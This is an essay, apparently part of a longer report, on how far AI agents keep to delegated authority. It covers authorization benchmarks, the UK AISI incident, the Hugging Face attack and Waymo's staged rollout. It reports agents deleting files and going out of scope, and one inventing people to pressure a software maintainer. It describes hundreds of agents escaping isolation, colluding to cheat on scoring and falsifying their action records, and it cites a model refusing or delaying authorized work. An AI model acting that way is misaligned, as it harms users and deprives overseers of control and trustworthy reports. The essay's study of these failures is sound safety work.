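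Approval also requires the agent to ask when it should, which agents do not always do. Even an accurate request can omit the danger. If the travel agent asked to buy the cheap flight into a hurricane, every line on the screen would be true, but the reviewer would have to know about the storm from somewhere else. Designers choose what to display based on the dangers they have thought of, so the screen may well omit the fact that matters in an unforeseen event.

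People may not look at evidence even when it is on the screen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which AI suggestions that wrongly cleared a patient cut the median share of cancers that readers found from 71 to 39 percent. Eye tracking showed that the readers also spent less time looking at those cases. These readers had trained for years to recognize cancer, while a reviewer facing an event that nobody has imagined does not even know what to look for.

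Training can only partly solve this problem because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She suggested having operators practice on rare faults that the trainer knows about but they don't, so that they learn general ways to work out what is wrong. A reviewer with 12 seconds for each request doesn't have time for that kind of diagnosis.

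## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

Requiring human approval or capping spending helps only if the agent stops to ask and keeps its payments under the cap. Whether it does depends largely on how the principal imposes the limit. A stated limit is an instruction, such as "don't send anyone more than $1,000", that the agent has to understand, remember and apply. An enforced limit is built into the software around the agent, such as a wallet that rejects any larger transfer.

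Lobstar Wilde badly undervalued the tokens it gave away, so an instruction to send no more than $1,000 might not have stopped it. A wallet that enforced the same limit using the tokens' market value would have blocked the transfer. But many of the conditions in a delegation envelope, such as whether an action fits the task, are hard for software to check, so principals still rely heavily on instructions.

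### When nothing enforces the limit

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how well agents keep to stated limits. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and turned each into a task with a list of actions the agent could take but had no permission to take. In one illustration, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some of them. The researchers then varied the setting, the possible harm and the pressure on the agent to expand the 44 cases into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks.

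The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. Each task also had a permitted way to finish, and a simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one harness (the software around a model) to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, a Chinese model. The harness could matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14 percent of runs in two of the harnesses and 19 percent in the other, so a principal who changes the harness may need to test the model again.

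More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of out-of-authorization actions, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1 percent also included such an action, which a principal who checks only the finished work could easily miss.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). An ordinary pressure might come from an old file or another person's message. Security measures that detect only attacks would therefore miss much of the problem.

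Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference. An agent that notices a limit is probably more likely both to ask about it and to respect it, and some tasks may make the limit easier to notice. Researchers could test whether asking helps by requiring agents to ask in a randomly chosen half of the runs. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed, whereas real users suffer from approval fatigue.

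Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, so their results do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. But they may also have missed violations that were not on their lists of actions, or that arise in work longer than the five minutes they gave each run.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an even harsher test, in which 13 models were given tasks with a tempting but unauthorized shortcut. The models that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks overstepped their authority in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Weaker models overstepped less, partly because they completed less of the work. For 86 percent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was seldom necessary. But the researchers kept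 only tasks on which trial agents had taken the shortcut at least twice in eight attempts, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday behavior.

### Knowing which rule applies

Some agents break a rule because they look for it too late. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) studied agents that work inside companies and can open far more records than the person making a request is allowed to see. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new supplier. Company policy forbids opening the supplier's bank details until someone has verified the supplier. An agent that opens the policy and the bank details at the same time may then correctly refuse to pay, but it has already seen a confidential record.

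In one study, AI agents attempted two versions of each of 100 tasks. The request was the same in both versions, but according to company records, it was authorized in only one. An agent passed if it did the work in the authorized version and broke no rules in either. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8 percent of the time.

In 78 percent of the violations in the unauthorized versions, the agent looked at protected information too early, usually at its first step. In another 12 percent, it took an action, such as making a payment or disclosing information, before it had enough evidence. In only 9 percent had it seen the relevant facts and made the wrong decision. These shares depend on the choice of tasks. Zhao and Lin restricted the reading of records in 42 of the 100 tasks, and they selected tasks partly by how models performed on them.

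The two leading models failed in opposite ways. The only forbidden action Google's Gemini 4 Neon took was reading protected records too early, which it did in about a third of the unauthorized cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did this, but it refused or delayed 32 percent of the requests it had authority to carry out. A company that counted only violations would prefer Astra, but it would overlook the authorized work that Astra refused or delayed.

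On a separate set of 12 tasks, Zhao and Lin gave agents a short checklist of the conditions to confirm, without saying whether those conditions held. Success rates rose from 31 to 86 percent, depending on the model, to at least 97 percent for all four models. The agents could apply the rules once they knew which ones mattered. But somebody had to write the checklist, and nobody would know what to put on it for an event they hadn't foreseen.

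### Limits that disappear between agents

A stated limit can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions. For example, an agent had to prepare a batch of payments but not issue any until the user approved. A single agent carried out a reserved action in at most 1 percent of tasks, whichever model it used. That rate is far lower than in AuthorizationBench, perhaps because MASDRIFT's users stated explicitly which actions they reserved.

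When supervisor agents divided the same work among subordinates, the rate of overstepping rose to an average of 11.7 percent. It was 2.7 percent with one level of supervisors and 19.8 percent with three. More than 70 percent of the failures to pass on the user's restriction happened at the first handoff, when an agent weakened or omitted it while restating the task. Networks of equal agents, with no supervisor, overstepped in 0.7 percent of tasks. But they completed 86 percent of the tasks, compared with 97 percent for the supervised teams, so a company that wants more tasks completed has a reason to choose supervised teams despite the higher risk.

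Combining two models in a supervised team created a danger that testing them separately did not reveal. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 1.0 percent of tasks, and teams made up of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 9.4 percent. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate was 24.9 percent. As leader, Sol often dropped the restriction in both the all-Sol and mixed teams, but Sol workers usually stayed within it anyway.

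Xu and colleagues tried two ways of enforcing the limits. One checked each action against rules that a separate agent had derived from the user's original request. This reduced unauthorized actions with every model and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passed a list of permissions down the chain of agents, and each agent could narrow the list but not widen it. This stopped the unauthorized actions but also blocked up to 54.5 percent of the necessary ones, because supervisors could not foresee which permissions their subordinates would need.

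The second result makes it harder to follow the advice of Tomašev and colleagues that each agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. An agent that delegates has to forecast which permissions those are, and it has the same trouble forecasting as any other principal.

Xu and colleagues compare their results with an accident in July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and traced it to an agent that had full access to the user's files, which the request had never authorized. If the software had limited the agent to the project folder, a misunderstanding could have destroyed only that folder.

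### The British tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, asked agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions on the real internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The affected runs were not all independent, because some later agents used material that an earlier one had left behind.

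In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

AISI had made the conditions unusually open by switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowing internet access so that the agents could download tools. It had neither expected nor intended the agents to use that access against real people, but it did not enforce that limit. According to OpenAI, the instructions named some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

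Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, sees this as mostly a human failure. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Some of the instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible unless the agent went out of scope. But agents overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, points out that similar behavior has appeared in models from several companies that have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

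AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An expiry date on that permission would have forced a review. AISI now plans to use finer controls on network access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI did have enforced limits when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, earlier the same month. It was running tens of thousands of agents on difficult cybersecurity problems. It intended each agent to work alone, and its software was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. But weaknesses in internal infrastructure that the agents shared let them exchange messages and get online.

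OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task, so the checklist that worked so well for Zhao and Lin would probably not have helped here.

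Many of the agents worked on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. In effect, they had no safe default for a task they could not do, such as stopping and reporting that it seemed impossible.

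Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity disabled a shared service, so security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The staff in charge of the repair did not realize what the messages meant, and by July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company failed to act on several warnings. As at Knight Capital, the staff repaired one fault without asking what other faults the same cause could produce.

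In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a specialist who helped investigate the attack, lists what she got wrong about it even after learning that it had happened. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately to steal answers. She did not expect hundreds of agents to organize themselves, or some to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. She was also surprised by how hard they tried to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined.

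The investigation concentrated on one week and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. It still reveals a weakness in testing agents one at a time, because the agents' failures were no longer independent once one agent could pass a discovery to the others.

### Signs of improvement

Newer models have done better on some tests. In Zhao and Lin's unauthorized cases, GPT-6 Astra broke a rule 23.2 percent of the time, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra did so 7.7 percent of the time. The newer model also completed more of the authorized work, 67 percent against 53 percent, so it did not improve simply by refusing more. This suggests that developers can influence how well a model stays within its authority.

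Test results are weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use, because it may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. It might be more careful because it expects someone to check, or overstep its authority more readily because it thinks nothing is real. AISI could not determine to what extent its agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

Monitoring actual use avoids part of this problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 overstepped in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. Mythos 5.1 is a later version of the model that took most of the out-of-scope actions in AISI's tests. A completion is a single response by the model, and a long task may need hundreds. If each task takes 500 completions, a rate just below 0.01 percent could affect almost one task in 20. The reported rate also excludes any violations that the monitoring missed.

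### Forecasting whether a limit will hold

In the payments example, a $1,000 cap reduced the highest expected loss from $1,000,000 a month to $1,000. That calculation assumed that the agent could not exceed the cap. If the company only states the cap, and *v* is the chance that the agent disregards it when making a mistaken payment, then

expected cost of a mistake = *v* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *v*) × $1,000

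At the higher error rate, the agent makes one mistake a month. The table uses two of the rates from the tests above as illustrations, but agents might obey a spending cap more or less often.

| Chance that the agent disregards the cap | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect enforcement) | $1,000 |
| 0.1 percent | $1,999 |
| 7.7 percent | $77,923 |
| 19.2 percent | $192,808 |

Even with a violation rate *v* of 19.2 percent, the stated cap removes four-fifths of the expected loss. But the company could still make the single $1,000,000 payment that might close the business, and it now has to estimate *v* as well as the error rate. To be 95 percent confident that *v* is below 0.1 percent, it would need about 3,000 trials without a violation, and it should repeat them whenever it changes the model or the harness.

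Estimating *v* is still easier in one way than predicting every event, because the company can repeat a trial many times. But trials cover only situations somebody thought of, and *v* may be much higher in an unforeseen one. The confusion that causes a mistaken payment may also make the agent misapply the cap, as could have happened with Lobstar Wilde's tokens.

When a barrier enforces the cap, what matters is whether the agent can get around the barrier rather than whether it will obey. Suppose the agent tries to exceed the cap in 7.7 percent of cases and the barrier fails one time in 100. If those chances are independent, the expected loss falls to about $1,770 a month. They may well not be independent, because a persistent agent can keep looking for weaknesses, and the Hugging Face attackers shared the ones they found.

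The company therefore gains most by placing the cap where the agent has no access, such as at the company's bank, or by keeping little money in the account the agent uses. It then needs to know very little about the agent's intentions or what might go wrong with a payment. But it still has to judge how good the agent is at breaking into computer systems, a skill that forecasters underestimated in the survey Epoch AI examined.

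## When do better forecasts or a good record justify wider authority?

Tight limits hold up useful work, so a principal will want to know when to loosen them. One possible reason to do so is a forecast good enough to show what the system would do with more authority. Another is a long record of work without failures.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones and searches for recent information. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a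 final answer.

Half the questions on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The other half come from prediction markets and similar sites, and only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on those.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, but teamwork did improve accuracy in the IARPA tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

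The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 percent of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. A year earlier, the professionals had led the bot team by 20 points. In a separate Metaculus contest, a bot was in first place in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people.

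Much of this skill may depend on other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price on each market question, which combines many people's opinions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that 442 of 527 entries did worse than that price. No entry was demonstrably better than the price after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The institute's own baseline models, which lack the leading entries' tools, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50 percent every time scores 50. There is no prediction market on whether one company's agent will misdirect a payment, so a principal would have to rely on forecasts made without a market price.

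AI forecasters are more useful for setting the size of a limit. Predicting the total a company will pay next month is much like answering the data-series questions on which AI systems did best. If the forecast is for a busy December, the company could raise its aggregate limit for that month alone, instead of keeping it high enough for December all year.

### Forecasting the effect of a decision

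Before widening an agent's authority, a principal wants to know what will happen if the agent gets it. This is a conditional question, but most forecasting tournaments use unconditional ones, such as who will win an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks AI systems are at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but notes that nobody has shown the same for conditional ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts there told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that top superforecasters are probably still ahead.

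Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because companies do not raise caps at random. Suppose the payments agent is equally likely to be reliable or careless. If the company raised the cap to $10,000, a reliable agent would lose it $1,000 a month and a careless one $9,000. The company plans to raise the cap only if the agent passes a test, and the test is right nine times in ten. If the company does raise the cap, the agent is probably reliable, so the expected monthly loss is

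0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $9,000 = $1,800

A manager who reads this forecast and skips the test faces an expected loss of $5,000, the average for the two kinds of agent. The $1,800 was a correct answer to "how much will we lose if we raise the cap?", but it depended on the company raising the cap for the reason it had planned. The manager needed a causal forecast, which compares raising the cap with leaving it alone while everything else stays the same.

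Alexander describes a way to build causal forecasts from conditional ones. The forecaster estimates the outcome under many combinations of circumstances, then compares combinations that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations. That is far too many for a person to estimate, but an AI system could do it with little compute. At least one company does something like this, although there are no studies of how well it works.

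Such a study is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened after the opposite decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. A company could run its agent on a copy of last year's invoices, once under each cap, but the copy would not include any fraud that a higher cap might attract.

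Forecasts of AI progress are another weak point for both people and machines. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI has since done so. Some experts he consulted don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem, but a principal who plans to give next year's model wider authority depends on such forecasts.

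### Asking a system to judge its own authority

Although AI systems forecast well, an agent's estimate of how much authority it can handle depends on the same abilities that the principal is unsure about. If an agent misunderstands a payment, that misunderstanding will probably also make it misjudge its chance of getting the payment wrong. Lobstar Wilde, for example, would have forecast a loss of about $300.

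The agent's goals may also differ from the principal's. Like the hospital's mask agent, it would then have a reason to exaggerate, especially if its report determined its cap.

A separate AI forecaster with nothing to gain would have no motive to skew its forecasts. It might still make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model, and the principal would have to decide how far to trust it. A partial solution is to let AI forecasts tighten a limit automatically but require other evidence to loosen it. A bad forecast could then block useful work but could not give the agent more authority. This would suit a payments agent better than a reactor's cooling system, where stopping is dangerous.

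### What a clean record can prove

A track record shows what a system actually did with the authority it had. Suppose an agent fails at each task with probability *p*, and failures are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and take logarithms:

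*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than one time in 20. This is the 95 percent upper bound, and the true rate may be much lower. The last column applies the rule to the company that makes 1,000 payments a month:

| Tasks without a failure | 95 percent upper bound | Time needed |
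|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 9 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 years |

One failure in *n* tasks raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so an agent that has failed once needs about 4,700 tasks in total to support the same bound as 3,000 tasks without a failure.

The company could use this rule to raise its cap in stages. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of up to $1,000 a month, and that a failed payment costs the full cap, *c*. With 1,000 payments a month, the expected loss after *n* payments without a failure is at most 1,000 × (3/*n*) × *c*, so the cap can be as high as *n*/3 dollars. Three months without a failure would justify a cap of $1,000, and 30 months would justify a cap of $10,000.

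This schedule assumes that the agent is as reliable with large payments as with small ones, but its record covers only payments under the old cap. Larger payments may go to foreign suppliers or depend on contracts the agent has never had to read. Only 20 of the company's 1,000 monthly payments exceed $1,000, so a clean record of 3,000 large payments would take 12.5 years to build.

A new version of the model can make the record obsolete even if the work stays the same. If the developer replaces the model every two months, no version will make more than 2,000 payments, and the company can never show a failure rate below about 1 in 670. Discarding the whole record may be too strict after a small change, and the company can rerun old cases on the new version. But versions can differ greatly. In Zhao and Lin's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra broke rules a third as often as GPT-6 Astra, and another update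 could just as well make an agent worse.

Failures may also be related. A fault like the scrambled list of account numbers affects a whole month's payments, so three clean months count as only three trials, not 3,000. That is too few for the approximation, but the exact formula shows that the company can be 95 percent confident only that such a fault would occur in fewer than 63 percent of months. It therefore still needs an aggregate limit.

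### When corrections hide errors

If people correct an agent's mistakes, the results will look better than the agent's own work. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In his worked example, the agent's own success rate is 66.7 percent, and a reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors. The success rate after review is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90

A manager who sees an agent succeed 90 percent of the time with a reviewer correcting its work might conclude that it no longer needs the reviewer. Without those corrections, the success rate would fall to 66.7 percent. Azevedo argues that a principal should base an agent's authority on its raw success rate, measured before anyone corrects its work.

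His example somewhat exaggerates the effect. The agent's true skill is 80 percent, but his formula lowers this to 66.7 percent because it gradually discounts old evidence. Starting from 80 percent, the rate after review would be 94 percent, only 1.18 times the raw rate. For a very reliable agent, the ratio is close to 1, as the same reviewer would raise a success rate of 99.9 percent to 99.97 percent. But errors are what matter for a payments agent, and removing the reviewer would multiply the number that get through by 3.3 in all these cases.

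A company can estimate the agent's raw error rate by recording what the agent proposed before anyone changed it. It must also allow for errors the reviewer missed, and it can estimate these by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the reviewer catches 70 percent of the planted errors and corrects 7 real payments in 10,000, the agent is probably getting about 10 in 10,000 wrong. This method also lets the agent build a record on large payments while a person still approves them.

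### Driverless taxis on new roads

Waymo has widened its cars' authority in stages, and it has far more data than any company could collect on a payments agent. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its expansion process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

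By June 2026, Waymo cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the count of human drivers' injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reports to the police. The result shows that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the drivers now on the road, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

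An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), also found a large advantage for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of crashes during Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers on comparable roads. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the cars had been in only two such crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new locations.

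They found no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows only that Waymo's fatal crash rate was below 0.06 per million miles, while the human rate was about 0.022. To show that its rate was lower than the human rate, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, regardless of fault. Waymo has now driven about twice that far, but still considers this too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

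The record also has some of the weaknesses described above. Waymo combines results from many versions of its software, because dividing them would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a related objection in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), that the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Remote staff also help the cars in unusual situations, so the record gives little indication of how the cars would do without that help. Many of them could not get it in time during the San Francisco power cut.

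Waymo's good results on surface streets have largely carried over from one city to another. In Atlanta, one of the newer cities, its cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. This is evidence that the cars learned something general about city driving.

The move to freeways went less well. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of testing. Its cars then drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes the resulting recall. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco.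 In another incident, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. At the end of the month, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and because the cars failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

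According to Waymo, the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a record that counted only crashes. The regulators acted because they counted entering a closed lane as a failure. The value of a record also depends on which events count as trials. A car that drives a million freeway miles and meets 100 closures has had only 100 chances to show that it handles them properly. Even if it made no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on its failure rate at closures at 3 percent.

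Waymo's expansion in stages made it easier to withdraw its authority to drive on freeways when problems arose there. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and left the rest in force (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

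Waiting for more evidence can also cause harm. Waymo's figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes for every million miles its cars drive in place of people. At that rate, if a regulator blocked 10 million miles of such driving and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 31 more injury crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND study, which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is strong for letting the cars into another city much like the ones they already serve, but much weaker for freeways, because both safety comparisons exclude freeways and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

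## Do limits still help when the stakes are the long-term future?

California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways in November because the state controlled the permit and people could still drive themselves. Authority could be harder to take back if AI systems came to run most of an economy or an army. People might no longer be able to do the work without them, and a capable enough system might resist attempts to switch it off. Expiry dates and expansion in stages would then stop working, because both depend on people being able to refuse to renew or extend a system's authority.

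### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision, using the example of whether to preserve a redwood forest or log it. Logging can be postponed but not undone. If people may later learn more about what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has an extra benefit, called its option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

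Suppose that handing a decision permanently to an AI system gains 10 if the system turns out well and loses 20 if it turns out badly. The chance that it turns out well is 80 percent, so the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If people wait, at a cost of 1, and then find out which kind of system they have, they will hand over the decision only to a good one:

0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

Before its cost, waiting is worth 8, so it is the better choice as long as it costs less than 4. But if people learn nothing while they wait, they face the same gamble later and have paid 1 for the delay. Other conditions give other answers:

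| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Hand over now, permanently | 4 |
| Wait, then know | 7 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 3 |
| Wait for a test that is right nine times in ten | 5.8 |
| Hand over now, but take the decision back from a bad system after losing 2 | 7.6 |

Handing over now is the best choice if people can easily undo it, because they learn by trying the system and lose little if it is bad. The case for waiting therefore depends on the handover being hard to undo and on the test being accurate enough. Running the test lowers the payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the test is right more than 75 percent of the time. A test that is right less than two-thirds of the time would be worthless even without that loss, because handing over would be the best choice whatever the result.

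It may be hard to test how an AI system would behave without limits. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that a system that did not share people's aims would begin to act against them only once it could get away with it. If so, its good behavior under tight limits would be poor evidence of what it would do without them.

A larger possible loss makes the problem worse because people need more confidence in a system before handing over authority permanently. If a bad system would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, they would have to be about 99 percent sure that the system was good for a permanent handover to break even. A payments agent could support that confidence by making about 300 payments without a failure, but people cannot repeat a handover of the long-term future to collect similar evidence.

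### Systems that some people would not build

One response is to avoid building systems that nobody could control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits fixed in advance.

One proposed scale sorts agents into five levels. At the first four, developers decide which functions exist, even if the agent chooses which to use and when. At the fifth, the agent can create new functions, including ones that get around a barrier, so the developers no longer know everything it can do. A principal who forecasts badly therefore has good reason to stop at the fourth level, where a restriction on a fixed set of functions can still hold in an event that nobody foresaw.

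Mitchell and her co-authors also considered how autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that the risks grow with autonomy for all 14, while the benefits may also grow for five. They based these judgments on research and product descriptions and did not measure harm. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. This incident supports keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence against agents that write code, many of which are already on sale. Running such an agent's programs on an isolated computer still limits it if the isolation holds, but at OpenAI the isolation failed.

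Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objects to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would welcome very capable tools that lack at least one of these. He argues that a system with all three could replace people outright, and that people could not supervise one far more intelligent than themselves. He compares the person in charge of such a system to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand what the company was doing.

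Aguirre would enforce this line with caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. The chips could require a license that covers a certain amount of computing and then runs out, so withholding the next license would stop the system. This combines an aggregate limit with an expiry date, and nobody has to predict what the system would do. But the cap would go out of date. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold each year. If that rate applied to the most capable systems, developers working within the cap five years from now could achieve what would take nearly 100 times the cap today. He acknowledges the problem and expects governments might have to lower the cap or regulate capabilities directly.

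He writes that people may eventually choose to build more independent systems, but that humanity as a whole should make such an irreversible decision deliberately, after it has learned how to do so safely. This argument from option value also applies to the limits themselves, because a permanent ban would close off a choice just as a permanent handover would. Permissions should still lapse if people forget to renew them, but a ban on an irreversible step should stay in force until people decide to lift it, so that they can't give up control by missing a deadline.

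### Preparing instead of predicting

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put less weight on stopping particular systems. They argue that people cannot predict a powerful technology's effects on society from the technology alone. Few observers expected chatbots to reinforce some users' delusions, while a widely predicted wave of AI manipulation in elections did not happen. They recommend resilience, the ability to notice harm, absorb it and adapt.

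Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, so hospitals, courts and companies have many chances to shape what it does. They also want many of the limits on AI's power to be outside the AI systems, such as a bank's limit on transfers, so that a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

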